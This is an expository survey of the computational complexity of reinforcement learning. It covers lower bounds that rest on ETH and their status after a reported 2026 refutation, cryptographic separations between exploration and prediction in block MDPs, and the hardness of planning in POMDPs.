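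Forced flips prevent this if each round contains enough of them. To guarantee that, the proof starts from a formula in which each variable appears in at most b clauses. The formula is either satisfiable or every assignment violates at least a fraction ε of its clauses. The game stops as soon as an assignment satisfies more than a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses, since this shows that the formula is satisfiable. Until then, each round starts with at least εn unsatisfied clauses. One flip affects at most b of them, so the agent must make at least εn/b flips before no suitable clauses remain.

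With x flips in every round, the product of all the factors is about e^(−0.4αx). An agent that never comes close to satisfying the formula therefore earns a reward with probability at most e^(−cn), where c is about 0.4αε/b. The optimal value is close to 1, because the best policy reaches z in the first round after at most n flips.

The rest of the proof follows the 2022 pattern, except that a learner now needs about e^(cn) steps to detect that it is running on a simulation. This time the formula may have many solutions, and the environment can use any of them as z. The solver stops and outputs "yes" when it finds the first nearly satisfying assignment, so it never has to compute a reward that depends on z.

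Both d and H are of order n^4 here, so n is of order d^(1/4) and H^(1/4). Therefore, under rETH, any randomized algorithm that finds a policy within 1/8 of the optimum with probability 9/10 needs time at least exponential in min(d^(1/4), H^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors. These factors arise because converting an ordinary 3-SAT formula into one with the gap ε lengthens it by a factor of polylog n (a fixed power of log n). The conversion uses a version of the PCP theorem, a result about proofs that a checker can verify by reading a few symbols. The lower bound gives no size at which learning becomes infeasible, because α, ε and b are unspecified constants.

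Kane and colleagues also give two algorithms for the problem, which limit how far the lower bound could be raised. One tries a fine grid of weight vectors, which takes time exponential in d. The other, which they credit to Ruosong Wang, cuts the horizon into √H blocks and searches all action sequences within each block. At the boundaries between blocks, it keeps only d representative state-action pairs and uses linearity to compute the values of the others from these. Errors grow by a factor of about 2d per block, so the total time is exponential in √H, up to a logarithmic factor. The best upper bound is therefore exponential in min(d, √H).

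A second version of the game nearly closes the gap for the horizon. It uses polynomials of degree about 2 log n instead of quadratics, so order n rounds are enough, H falls to order n², and the lower bound becomes exponential in √H. However, this version requires at least H^(log H) features, which grows faster than any polynomial in H. Whether the same bound holds with polynomially many features was left open.

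### The refutation of ETH

OpenAI announced its refutation on 26 October 2026. Its algorithm decides whether a formula with at most k literals per clause is satisfiable, and counts the solutions, in time 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)) for every fixed k, up to a polynomial factor. Fortnow described the result on Computational Complexity and noted that the accompanying proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still subexponential and so also refutes ETH. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an independent refutation, also checked in Lean. An internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October without human input.

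*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) sets out the recursion that produces the square root in the exponent. Anthropic's algorithm translates the formula into a network of K tables that share strings of bits. The number of solutions is a sum over all values of the shared bits. Each level of the recursion rewrites the requirement that two tables agree on a string as a signed sum of terms that are faster to compute, then merges groups of tables. Each level handles the square of the number of tables that the level below handles, so log K doubles, while each shared bit's contribution to the exponent falls by a factor of √2. After many levels, the contribution per bit is proportional to 1/√log K.

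These algorithms are deterministic, and a deterministic algorithm is a randomized one that ignores its coins. So rETH is false too.

These algorithms will not make it easier to solve any formula small enough to write down. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculates from the stated parameters that the version of OpenAI's algorithm that achieves the main bound simply tries every assignment on inputs with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe contains only about 2^266 atoms. For Anthropic's algorithm, Majdoddin estimates that the proved bound for general 3-SAT beats the best earlier algorithms only above about 2^(8.6 × 10^9) variables, even after several improvements.

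In practice, the refutation changes nothing for learned agents. But the lower bounds are asymptotic too, so someone who dismisses the new algorithms because their guarantees are asymptotic can't also cite the exponential lower bound as a statement about a particular agent.

### What the reductions still prove

Theorem 1.5, the 2023 theorem, and Karimi and Tan's exponential bound for softmax policies remain true as implications, but they no longer support their conclusions because their premise has been refuted. The refutation doesn't show that fast learners exist, since the reductions turn a fast learner into a fast 3-SAT algorithm but not the reverse. Fortnow makes the general point that the failure of ETH doesn't make its consequences false.

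Fortnow also stresses that the new algorithms are narrow. They don't yield a faster algorithm for the travelling salesman problem, for instance, because translating it into 3-SAT adds too many variables. P versus NP remains open, and the 2022 theorem that excludes polynomial-time learners unless NP = RP still holds.

The reductions don't use rETH, which is applied only in the last step. Any other assumption that limits the speed of 3-SAT algorithms can replace it. Neither paper states the bounds below, but they follow from the reductions.

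Proposition 1.6 turns a fast learner into an algorithm that solves UNIQUE-3-SAT in 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which is faster than the published algorithms. If no randomized algorithm is that fast, Theorem 1.5 holds as written. A much weaker assumption gives a bound of the same form. If r is a small power of n, the learning time ruled out is still d^(c′ log d / log log d), with a smaller constant c′, and the resulting solver takes 2^(n^c) steps, where c can be arbitrarily small. Valiant and Vazirani's reduction from 3-SAT to UNIQUE-3-SAT adds variables, but this only changes c. So this bound holds if, for some c > 0, no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps. Gasarch proposed the deterministic form of this assumption as a replacement for ETH on the blog Computational Complexity.

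The 2023 bound already ignores logarithmic factors, and the new algorithms improve on exhaustive search by factors of that size. If, for some constant C, no randomized algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n/(log n)^C), then the reduction still gives a lower bound of the same form, with a few more logarithmic factors hidden in it.

The Satisfiability Hypothesis, a cleaner replacement for ETH, predates it. Stearns and Hunt conjectured in 1990 that satisfiability has no algorithm running in time 2^(L^(1−ε)), for any ε above 0, on formulas of length L. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, proved that this hypothesis is equivalent to the same statement about 3-SAT with n in place of L. The new algorithms don't contradict it, because n log log n / √log n grows faster than n^(1−ε) for every ε above 0. Brunner and colleagues also showed that lower bounds based on ETH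 typically still hold under this hypothesis, with an arbitrarily small loss in the exponent, and that their results extend to randomized algorithms. For the 2023 reduction, this loss changes the 1/4 in the exponent to 1/4 − ε.

The table lists the options for the three-action problem, with M standing for the smaller of d and H.

| Assumption about randomized algorithms for 3-SAT | Status | Learning times it excludes |
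|---|---|---|
| For some c > 0, none runs in 2^(cn) (rETH) | Refuted | None |
| For some C, none runs in 2^(n/(log n)^C) | Open | e^(M^(1/4)), up to logarithmic factors |
| For every ε > 0, none runs in 2^(n^(1−ε)) | Open | e^(M^(1/4−ε)), for every ε > 0 |
| For some c > 0, none runs in 2^(n^c) | Open | e^(M^(c/4−ε)), for every ε > 0 |
| None runs in polynomial time (NP ≠ RP) | Open | Every polynomial in M |

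Each assumption in the table implies the ones below it, so the lower rows are safer and exclude less.

A small reduction in the exponent of known algorithms would refute the assumptions closest to rETH. No faster algorithm seems to have appeared in the month after the refutation. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* (Goenka and Jhanwar, 2026), dated 28 November, still uses 2^(O(n/√log n)) for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n. Brunner and colleagues report that the assumption with 2^(L/(log L)^C) is false for C below 1/2 and open for C of 1/2 or more. But the exponents n/√log n and n/log n differ only by a factor of √log n, which is less than 4 for 10,000 variables. Reducing the exponent from n/√log n to n/log n would remove the direct route through Proposition 1.6.

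Majdoddin's limits on the new method don't rule out that improvement. For a class of algorithms that includes Anthropic's, Majdoddin proved that the cost per shared bit is at least 1/log₂ K. An algorithm that reached this limit would take about 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, which the assumption about UNIQUE-3-SAT rules out. A second limit, for algorithms with two merges in a certain balanced form, rules out running times of 2^(n^(1−ε)), which gives some support to the Satisfiability Hypothesis. Neither limit applies to other kinds of algorithms.

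The case for the replacements is otherwise much like the old case for ETH, which was that many people had looked for faster algorithms and failed. Gasarch points out that two other popular conjectures were refuted in the same month, when Anthropic found slightly faster algorithms for 3SUM (deciding whether three numbers in a list add up to zero) and for computing all shortest paths in a network. If someone found a 3-SAT algorithm that took 2^(√n) steps, the second and third assumptions in the table would be false, but the fourth could still hold for any c below 1/2. If it did, the learner's time would still be exponential in nearly M^(1/8).

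## Cryptographic evidence: exploring can be harder than predicting

Every assumption that could replace rETH concerns the hardest formulas of a given length, so the environments in these proofs may be contrived. A hardness proof also has little bearing on practice if reinforcement learning is hard only because it contains a supervised learning problem, in which a program learns from labelled examples to predict the labels of new ones. Theorists believe that supervised learning is intractable in the worst case for rich models such as neural networks, yet engineers routinely train such models successfully.

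Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2024), in *Exploration is Harder than Prediction*, asked whether reinforcement learning can take more computation than the supervised learning problem inside it. They constructed environments where, under a cryptographic assumption about randomly drawn instances, exploring takes more computation than predicting. They could not use a worst-case assumption because nobody had found a reduction from an NP-hard problem to learning in environments of this kind.

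### A few hidden states behind rich observations

The environments are block MDPs, which have a small number of hidden states. The agent sees only a random observation that depends on the current state. Two different states never produce the same observation, so each observation determines the hidden state. Suppose the warehouse cart has a camera. The hidden state is the cart's position and the condition of the floor ahead. The camera never takes the same picture twice, but every picture contains enough information to tell wet from dry. The decoder is the function that maps observations to hidden states. The learner knows a class Φ of candidate decoders, such as all neural networks of a certain size, but not which is correct.

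Nan Jiang and others showed in 2017 that a modest amount of data is enough to find a near-optimal policy. Their algorithm, OLIVE, needs a number of runs polynomial in the horizon, the number of actions, the number of hidden states, the required accuracy and log |Φ|, where Φ is the set of candidate decoders. The number of runs doesn't depend on the number of possible pictures, and it depends on the number of decoders only through the logarithm, as with fixed sequences of moves. If a decoder is a network with a million 16-bit weights, Φ has 2^16,000,000 members, but log₂ |Φ| is only 16 million. The general algorithms, however, take time polynomial in |Φ| itself, which is infeasible at that size.

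Golowich and colleagues compared two tasks in these environments. Regression is the supervised task of predicting the average label of a new observation from labeled examples, where the average label depends only on the hidden state. Reward-free exploration is the task of finding, without labels, a set of policies that reaches every hidden state about as often as any policy could. A tester who wants to see the cart in every situation it can get into faces this second task.

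### Noisy parity equations

The cryptographic assumption is about learning parities with noise, the task of finding a secret string of n bits from equations about it, some of which are wrong. Each equation gives the sum of a random subset of the bits, where 1 + 1 counts as 0. This sum is wrong with probability 1/2 − δ, where δ is the bias, so a smaller bias means more noise.

Suppose the secret is (1, 0, 1) and there are three correct equations:

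s₁ + s₂ = 1

s₂ + s₃ = 1

s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0

Gaussian elimination solves them by adding equations to cancel unknowns. Adding the first and third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0, and the first gives s₁ = 1. If noise changes the right-hand side of the second equation to 0, the same steps give (0, 1, 1), which has two wrong bits. The equations are still consistent, so the mistake goes unnoticed.

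Additional equations would show that something is wrong but not which equations to discard. Summing equations also makes the noise worse. A sum of two equations is wrong whenever exactly one of them is, so biases δ₁ and δ₂ combine to a bias of only 2δ₁δ₂. If 10% of the equations are wrong, a sum of two is wrong 18% of the time and a sum of twenty is wrong 49.4% of the time, almost as often as a random guess. For a secret of 1,000 bits, elimination sums hundreds of equations. Retrying with new equations doesn't help either, because the chance that 1,000 of them are all correct is about 2 × 10^(−46).

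By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, 9,000 equations are almost certainly enough to identify the secret, because it violates about 10% of them while any other string violates about half. The hard part is searching through the 2^1000 possible strings. No secret is easier to find than another, since anyone can turn equations about s into equations about s + t, for a known string t, by adding to each right-hand side the bits of t that the equation uses.

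Some algorithms are faster than exhaustive search. Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published one in 2003 that takes 2^(O(n/log n)) steps, and needs about that many equations, when the error rate is a constant below one half. Vadim Lyubashevsky's 2005 algorithm needs only slightly more than n equations but takes 2^(O(n/log log n)) steps. Noisy parity can therefore support the claim that a problem takes more than polynomial time, but not that it takes time 2^(cn).

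### Why an explorer faces more noise

A two-step environment illustrates the main idea. The hidden state starts as a random bit b. The agent chooses an action a, also a bit, and the next hidden state is b + a. Each observation has two parts. One is a noisy parity equation about a fixed secret, with the hidden bit added to its right-hand side. The other is an encrypted copy of the hidden bit, made by adding the bit to many more noisy equations. Anyone who knows the secret can decode the observation by taking a majority vote over these equations.

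In regression, each observation comes with a label. If the labels are unrelated to the hidden bit, their average is a good prediction. Otherwise a label matches the hidden bit (or its opposite) with probability of at least about 1/2 + ε. Adding the label to the right-hand side then cancels the hidden bit, up to the label's errors, and leaves an ordinary noisy equation with bias about 2δε. An algorithm that can handle this much noise finds the secret, which can then be used to decode everything else.

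An explorer has two observations from the same run and knows the action between them, but it has no labels. Adding the two equations and the action cancels the hidden bits but leaves the noise from both equations, so the bias is 2δ². With δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the bias is 0.002 for the learner with labels and 0.0002 for the explorer.

To show that the explorer has no better method, Golowich and colleagues converted noisy equations into runs of the environment. Take one equation with bias 2δ². Make up a second with random coefficients and a random right-hand side, then add the two to get a third. The second and third equations have exactly the joint distribution of two observations of the same hidden bit. The simulator gives one of them to the exploration algorithm, waits for its action and adds that action to the other. It has now simulated a run without ever knowing the hidden state. (The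 encrypted copies take some further equations with the same bias.)

In this environment, a policy that chooses a = b always reaches the hidden state 0 at the second step. A good explorer must reach it almost as often, so its actions must match the hidden bit most of the time. A solver for the less noisy equations can then use those actions as labels to find the secret. Fast exploration combined with such a solver would therefore also solve the noisier equations.

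### Longer runs and dependent noise

In the two-step environment, random actions reach each state half the time. The usual definition of exploration lets a policy fall short of the best policy by a polynomial factor, so random play would count as successful exploration. The full proof therefore uses longer runs, in which the agent has to guess a fresh random bit at every step and the hidden state records how many guesses have been right. An agent that can decode its observations always guesses correctly, while random play gets ten guesses right in only one run out of 1,024.

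In the guessing game, a learner also can't tell hidden states apart by labeling each observation with the action that led to it. Every fixed sequence of actions leads to the same distribution of hidden states, so these labels carry no information. When different actions lead to different states, regression on such labels does tell the states apart. Golowich and colleagues show that this method works whenever the hidden transitions are deterministic, even if random play almost never earns a reward.

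Longer runs complicate the proof, however, because the count of correct guesses depends on all the earlier bits and actions, which makes the observations within a run dependent. When the proof treats the hidden bits as part of the noise, the equations come in batches with dependent errors, but the standard assumption is about independent errors. Dependence can make the problem easy. If equations came in groups of three with exactly one wrong in each group, the sum of the three would always be wrong. Flipping the sum's right-hand side would give a correct equation, and Gaussian elimination would work again.

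The paper's main technical lemma allows some dependence between errors. Suppose each error in a batch of k equations has a probability within δ of 1/2, even given all the earlier errors in the batch. If δ is below 2^(−(k+3)), finding the secret is at least as hard as finding it from independent equations with bias 2^(k+2)·δ. For a batch of three, the bias grows by a factor of 32. The example with one wrong equation in three doesn't meet the condition, because the first two errors determine the third.

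The proof builds the batch one equation at a time. Each new error must depend on the earlier errors in a specific way, but nobody can compute the earlier errors without the secret. The procedure therefore adds a random selection of the earlier equations to a fresh one and sometimes flips the result. This adds the corresponding errors to the new equation's error without revealing them, and suitable selection probabilities give exactly the required dependence. Mixing in independent noise would be simpler, but it would require a starting bias on the order of √δ. That loss would eliminate the difference between a bias of δ and one of δ², which the separation depends on.

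Regression must also stay easy in the longer environment, where a label may be related only to a sum of several hidden bits. Adding several equations would normally increase the noise, so the construction correlates the errors within each observation. With probability 2δ all the errors are zero, and otherwise they are independent coin tosses. Any sum of the equations then has the same bias, δ, as a single equation.

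### What the separation theorem covers

The theorem assumes that no algorithm finds the secret in 2^(O(n/log log n)) steps when the bias is 2^(−n/log log n), even with a short hint that depends only on n. At that noise level, the best running-time bound that Golowich and colleagues could cite was 2^(O(n/log log log n)).

Under this assumption, for every constant C there is a family of block MDPs on which some algorithm solves regression with an error of at most 1/L^C, where L is the product of the horizon, the number of actions and the number of hidden states. On the same family, any exploration algorithm that reaches every state within a factor of L^C of the best possible frequency, up to a small additive allowance, needs more than K^C times as much data or time as that regression algorithm, where K bounds the size of the environment's description, including log |Φ|. The formal statement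 also limits the length of the algorithms and the size of the policies. The result depends on limiting computation, since an explorer with unlimited computing time needs only a number of runs polynomial in K.

If exploration took about as much computation as regression, a solver for bias δ would yield a solver for a bias close to δ², with extra computation polynomial in n and 1/δ. The proof repeats this conversion, roughly squaring the bias each time. Starting from Lyubashevsky's algorithm at moderate noise, this would reach a bias of 2^(−n/log log n) in 2^(O(n/log log n)) steps, which the assumption rules out.

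The gap is narrower than the paper's title may suggest. Regression itself takes more than polynomial time in these environments, and Golowich and colleagues point out that exploration might take no more than the square of the time regression takes. The horizon is also tiny, because the overhead of handling dependent noise grows exponentially with the square of the horizon. They set the horizon to the cube root of log n, where n is the length of the secret in bits, so with binary logarithms a horizon of 10 requires a secret of 2^1000 bits. The short horizon is also why the theorem covers reward-free exploration but not learning from rewards.

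### Learning from rewards with a regression oracle

A second theorem in the paper covers learning from rewards. It assumes the learner has a regression oracle, a subroutine that solves any regression problem about the environment in a single step. This models a developer whose neural networks predict well in practice, though theory can't explain why.

Golowich and colleagues instead assume that some pseudorandom permutation withstands attacks of 2^(ℓ^c) steps on strings of length ℓ, for some constant c above 0. Such a permutation scrambles bit strings using a key and looks random to anyone without the key, as block ciphers are meant to. Each observation in their environment is a scrambled combination of the hidden state and a random number. The agent has to guess a bit at every step and earns a reward of 1 only if every guess is right. With 30 steps, a fixed sequence of actions succeeds about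 twice in a billion runs.

To find a policy within 1/2 of the optimum, a learner then needs either time exponential in a power of the horizon or an oracle whose error is exponentially small in such a power. The oracle doesn't help because, without the key, observations look like random strings, and any labels the learner can compute are almost unrelated to the hidden states. The best prediction is therefore close to the average label, which the learner could compute without the oracle. A fast learner would thus give a fast way to break the permutation.

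This theorem rules out a general method for turning good prediction into good policies. It doesn't show that learning from rewards is harder than regression, since no fast regression algorithm exists in these environments either. The paper also proves a version without cryptographic assumptions, in which the decoder is a completely random function. That version rules out learners that make fewer than about 2^(H/8) oracle calls. But describing a random decoder takes exponentially many bits, so the general guarantee that a modest amount of data is enough no longer applies.

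A hardness result about a single algorithm is much weaker than one about all algorithms. *On Oracle-Efficient PAC RL with Rich Observations* (Dann, Jiang and colleagues, 2018) proved that OLIVE cannot be implemented efficiently unless P = NP, even with oracles for classification, linear programming and least squares. OLIVE keeps every value function consistent with the data and acts on the most optimistic one. Finding that function is NP-hard even in a small MDP whose states can be listed one by one. Other algorithms learn such MDPs in polynomial time, so the difficulty there comes from OLIVE's strategy rather than the task.

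In *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles*, Rohatgi and Foster (2025) later studied an oracle for regression on pairs of observations, where the average label depends on both hidden states. They proved that this oracle is necessary and sufficient for reward-free exploration in block MDPs, under a mild condition on the class of decoders. Pairs help in the two-step environment because a single observation carries no information about the action, but the two hidden bits together determine it. A learner can therefore use its own actions as labels for pairs. Predicting these labels means working with the sum of two noisy equations, which has the explorer's bias of 2δ², so the oracle's task includes the extra difficulty of exploring.

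Rohatgi and Foster also found that regression on single observations is enough if the agent can return to any observation it has already seen and continue from there. A simulator that can save and reload its state allows this, but a physical cart generally does not. However, they give cryptographic evidence that the corresponding oracle is not enough, even with such resets, in low-rank MDPs, a broader class whose transition probabilities factor through a short list of unknown features.

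### How secure the assumptions are

The evidence for the noisy parity assumption is the lack of a faster algorithm, as it was for ETH before its refutation. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman listed better noise tolerance as an open problem in 2003, and it was still open when Golowich and colleagues wrote in April 2024. Apart from constants, the exponent of the best algorithm they cite exceeds the exponent that the assumption rules out by a factor of only log log n / log log log n, which is below 3 even for a secret of 2^256 bits.

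The refutation of ETH doesn't carry over directly. Writing n or more dense parity equations as a 3-SAT formula in the obvious way adds on the order of n² variables, so the new 3-SAT algorithms would be slower than trying all 2^n secrets.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, saying only that the weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards agency NIST, so the announcement is no evidence for or against the hardness of noisy parity. Even a fast algorithm for noisy parity at the noise levels common in cryptography would not refute the assumption, which concerns equations that are wrong almost exactly half the time.

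Such discoveries threaten the oracle theorem less, because it needs only one secure pseudorandom permutation to exist, and breaking a particular cipher would leave other candidates. A better noisy parity algorithm would not necessarily undermine the separation theorem either. The theorem's reductions would still separate exploration from regression if, at some suitable noise level, equations with a bias of about δ² remained much harder to solve than equations with a bias of about δ.

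## Partial observation: a learnable model that is too hard to plan in

In a block MDP, every observation determines the hidden state, and the learner has to work out which state each observation indicates. Real sensors are often ambiguous, and finding a good policy can then be intractable even for a developer who knows every probability in the environment. Some algorithms learn such environments from a modest number of runs, but they rely on a planning subroutine that nobody knows how to run quickly.

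### Beliefs in place of states

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent sees an observation instead of the state, and the probability of each observation depends on the current state. The agent's belief is the probability of each state given its past actions and observations. After each action, the agent uses its belief and the transition probabilities to compute the probability of each possible new state. It then applies Bayes' rule, multiplying each of these probabilities by the chance that the state would produce the new observation and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

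Suppose the cart's floor sensor is right 80% of the time. Before any reading, the next stretch is wet with probability 1/4. The probability that the floor is wet and the sensor reads "wet" is 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.20, and the probability that the floor is dry and the sensor reads "wet" is 3/4 × 0.2 = 0.15. After a "wet" reading, the belief in a wet floor rises to 0.20/0.35, or about 57%. A second, independent reading of "wet" raises it to 84%. If the first reading had been "dry", the belief would have fallen to about 8%.

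The past matters only through the belief, so some optimal policy chooses each action from the current step and belief alone. But there are too many beliefs to list. With two actions and two readings, an agent can have 4^H different histories after H steps, more than 10^18 for H = 30, and each may lead to a different belief. A planner can round beliefs to a grid, but the number of points in a fine enough grid grows exponentially with the number of states.

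### Planning over a finite horizon

Planning in a POMDP whose observations carry no information means finding the best fixed sequence of moves, which is NP-hard. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* proves PSPACE-completeness by adding observations that the agent has to react to. The proof uses quantified formulas, such as "for every a there is a b such that (a or b) and (not a or not b)". The environment again hides a random clause. It sets each "for every" variable by a coin toss that the agent sees, and the agent sets each "there is" variable.

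In this example, the agent waits for a and gives b the opposite value, which satisfies both clauses and always earns the reward of 1. If it had to choose b first, its average reward would be at most 3/4. A policy with value 1 exists exactly when the formula is true, and deciding whether quantified formulas are true is PSPACE-complete. Planning is also in PSPACE, because an algorithm can search the tree of histories one branch at a time and keep only the current branch in memory.

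When a formula is false, a policy may fail on only one of exponentially many coin sequences. The reduction therefore shows only that nearly exact planning is hard, as Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi point out in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* (2022). In *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2001), Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk showed that it is also hard to find a policy within a constant factor or a constant margin of the best. For several versions of the problem, a polynomial-time algorithm with such a guarantee would imply P = NP or P = PSPACE.

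The best policy may also be too large to write down. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that optimal policies have no polynomial-size description in general, unless PSPACE equals a class only slightly above NP. Golowich and colleagues proved a similar result for near-optimal policies under a different assumption. Policies that use only the latest observation are easy to store, but they can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy, and finding the best of them is NP-hard.

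### Runs without an end

When runs never end, no algorithm can decide, for every POMDP, whether some policy has a value above a given threshold, as Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*. The same is true of deciding whether some policy avoids a set of bad states with more than a given probability.

The proof starts from probabilistic finite automata, which read a string symbol by symbol and change state at random with probabilities that depend on the symbol. Such an automaton is a POMDP without observations, in which the symbols are the actions and the string is the plan. No algorithm can decide whether some string makes the automaton accept with a probability above a threshold. Rote (2024) constructed an automaton with only 7 states and 5 symbols for which the question is undecidable, even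 though only the starting distribution varies.

The difficulty arises because a small random machine can compare numbers far too large for its memory. Lipton (2009), in *the unbounded power of randomness*, explains Rūsiņš Freivalds's method for checking whether a string has as many a's as b's. On each pass over the string, the automaton tosses a coin for every symbol, and a letter scores a point if all its coins land heads. The automaton stops when one letter has 100 points, and accepts unless the other has none. If the numbers are equal, a score of 100 to 0 has a probability of only about 2^(−99). The automaton also checks that the two numbers have the same remainder when divided by 1,000, which takes little memory. Unequal numbers that pass this check differ by at least 1,000, so the more numerous letter is at least 2^1000 times less likely to score on each pass.

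An automaton can use such comparisons to check a written record of a program's run, in which the lengths of blocks of symbols represent the contents of the program's memory. If the automaton reads its input only once, the input string must repeat the record many times. The automaton then accepts some string with high probability if and only if the program halts, and Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program halts.

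*Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that a search through all plans eventually finds one that exceeds the threshold if one exists, but may never stop otherwise. Such a search can therefore refute the claim that no plan causes damage with more than a given probability, but can't confirm it. The survey also claims undecidability for near-optimal policies with discounted rewards, which is too strong because discounting makes the horizon effectively finite.

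One version of the question is decidable. *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2013) considers whether some finite-memory policy achieves a long-run average reward of 1, the maximum, with probability one. This problem is EXPTIME-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. It therefore has no polynomial-time algorithm, and this result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. If the required average is "more than 1/2" instead, the question is undecidable again.

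### Learning with little data and an intractable planner

A learner that doesn't know the probabilities may need exponentially many runs as well. Suppose an agent must enter a secret code of H bits and gets no feedback before the last step. It may have to try all 2^H codes, one per run.

Informative sensors rule out such cases. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Undercomplete POMDPs* (Jin, Kakade and colleagues, 2020) proves that polynomially many runs are enough if there are at least as many observations as states and different beliefs about the state always predict measurably different readings. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (Liu, Chung and colleagues, 2022) extends this result to a broader class, called weakly revealing, which includes environments with more states than observations where the agent needs several steps to tell the states apart.

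Liu and colleagues' algorithm keeps every model of the environment that fits the data almost as well as the best-fitting one. It searches all these models and all policies for the pair with the highest predicted value, runs that policy, and adds the results to the data. If the policy achieves the value its model predicted, it is near-optimal, because the true model was among the candidates. Otherwise, the new data are evidence against that model. Polynomially many rounds are enough.

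The search over models and policies is the intractable step. Even if only the true model remained, finding its best policy would require solving the planning problem, and searching over models as well seems harder. The main algorithm of Jin and colleagues also depends on an optimisation subroutine that Golowich and colleagues consider likely to be intractable.

### Beliefs that forget their past

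Golowich and colleagues asked what makes planning easier. Their condition, observability, restricts only the sensor. Developers can usually add or improve sensors, but often can't change the transitions. The distance between two distributions is the sum of the absolute differences in probability. A sensor is γ-observable if, for any two beliefs b and b′, the distance between the predicted distributions of readings is at least γ times the distance between b and b′. For the cart's sensor, the predicted probability of "wet" is 0.2 + 0.6p when the belief in a wet floor is p, so γ is 0.6.

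Under this condition, an agent's starting belief soon stops mattering. Suppose two controllers watch the same stretch of floor, one starting with a belief of 25% that it is wet and the other with 75%. After six readings of "wet" and one of "dry", their beliefs are 99.7% and 99.97%. In general, the readings correct a wrong belief because it makes wrong predictions. Golowich and colleagues measure the error of a belief b′ relative to the correct belief b by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(b‖b′), which is zero only if the two are equal. Bayes' rule gives

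expected KL after the reading = KL before − KL between the predicted distributions of readings.

Observability guarantees that the last term is positive whenever the beliefs differ. An action can't increase the divergence on average, because both controllers apply the same transition probabilities. A single misleading reading can still increase it, so the result holds only on average.

This argument alone shows forgetting that is too slow for planning, because errors add up over the run and the planner would have to store more steps than the run contains. Golowich and colleagues used a finer argument to prove that the expected error shrinks exponentially with the number of observations. A near-optimal policy therefore needs only a window of recent actions and observations whose length is proportional to log(SH/ε)/γ⁴, for S states, horizon H and error ε.

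The planner lists every possible window and starts each one from a uniform belief. It then works backwards from the last step to find the best action for each window. With two actions and two readings, a window of 10 steps has about a million possible contents, compared with about 10^120 full histories at a horizon of 200. With A actions and O observations, the running time is

H · (OA)^(C log(SH/ε)/γ⁴)

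for some constant C. This is quasi-polynomial, since the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022), in *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, then gave a quasi-polynomial algorithm for learning when the probabilities are unknown. It explores with a small set of policies whose results, in combination, represent those of all other policies, and so avoids the search over optimistic models.

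The proven constants are far too large for practical use. The detailed proof contains a factor of 2^(−40), so for the cart's sensor the error bound halves only about every six trillion steps. The two controllers, however, agreed after seven readings.

Observability has to hold for all pairs of beliefs, not just pairs of individual states. Suppose state A shows reading 1 or 2 with equal probability, B shows 3 or 4, C shows 1 or 3, and D shows 2 or 4. If the environment picks between A and B with equal probability at every step, all four readings are equally likely. The same happens with C and D, so the agent never learns which pair the environment is using. Golowich and colleagues hide the clauses of a formula in such pairs, which makes planning hard again.

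### The matching lower bound

To show that their algorithm is close to optimal, Golowich and colleagues turned a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses into a long series of trials. Each trial works like the environment for fixed sequences of moves, with a new random clause. The agent gets a reward of 1 only if it satisfies that trial's clause in every trial. At each step, the sensor shows the whole state, including the clause, with probability γ, and otherwise shows a random state.

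In some trials the sensor reveals nothing, so the agent has to choose its assignment blindly. If the formula is unsatisfiable, a blind assignment fails with probability at least 1/m, so over enough trials the value of every policy drops to 1/2 or less. If the formula is satisfiable, the agent can guarantee a value of 1 by choosing a satisfying assignment.

The resulting theorem rules out planners that take K^(o(log K/γ)) steps, where K is the largest of S, A, O and H. Its proof assumed ETH, so the theorem is no longer supported. But for constant γ, the environment has only about 2^(O(√n)) states, so a polynomial-time planner would still solve 3-SAT in 2^(O(√n)) steps, far faster than the algorithms known in October 2026.

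The construction also gives a bound that assumes only NP ≠ RP, although Golowich and colleagues don't state it. With γ = 1/n, the agent sets one variable per step, the sensor reveals nothing in over a third of the trials, and the size of the environment is polynomial in n. Unless NP = RP, no polynomial-time algorithm can find a policy within 1/4 of the best. The sensor is still informative enough for Liu and colleagues' theorem to apply, so polynomially many runs provide enough data to determine such a policy. This computational-statistical gap therefore doesn't depend on ETH.

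### A condition that a developer can check

A developer has to know γ to use the window guarantee, but computing the best γ for a given sensor is NP-hard. *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs* (Dobson, Jog and Shiu, 2026) proves this and proposes an alternative condition. A sensor is ρ-decodable if some rule for guessing the state from a single reading is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the true state is. For the cart, guessing the state that the sensor reports gives a ρ of 0.8. Linear programming finds the best ρ in polynomial time. Every γ-observable sensor is also (γ²/9)-decodable, and some sensors are decodable but not observable.

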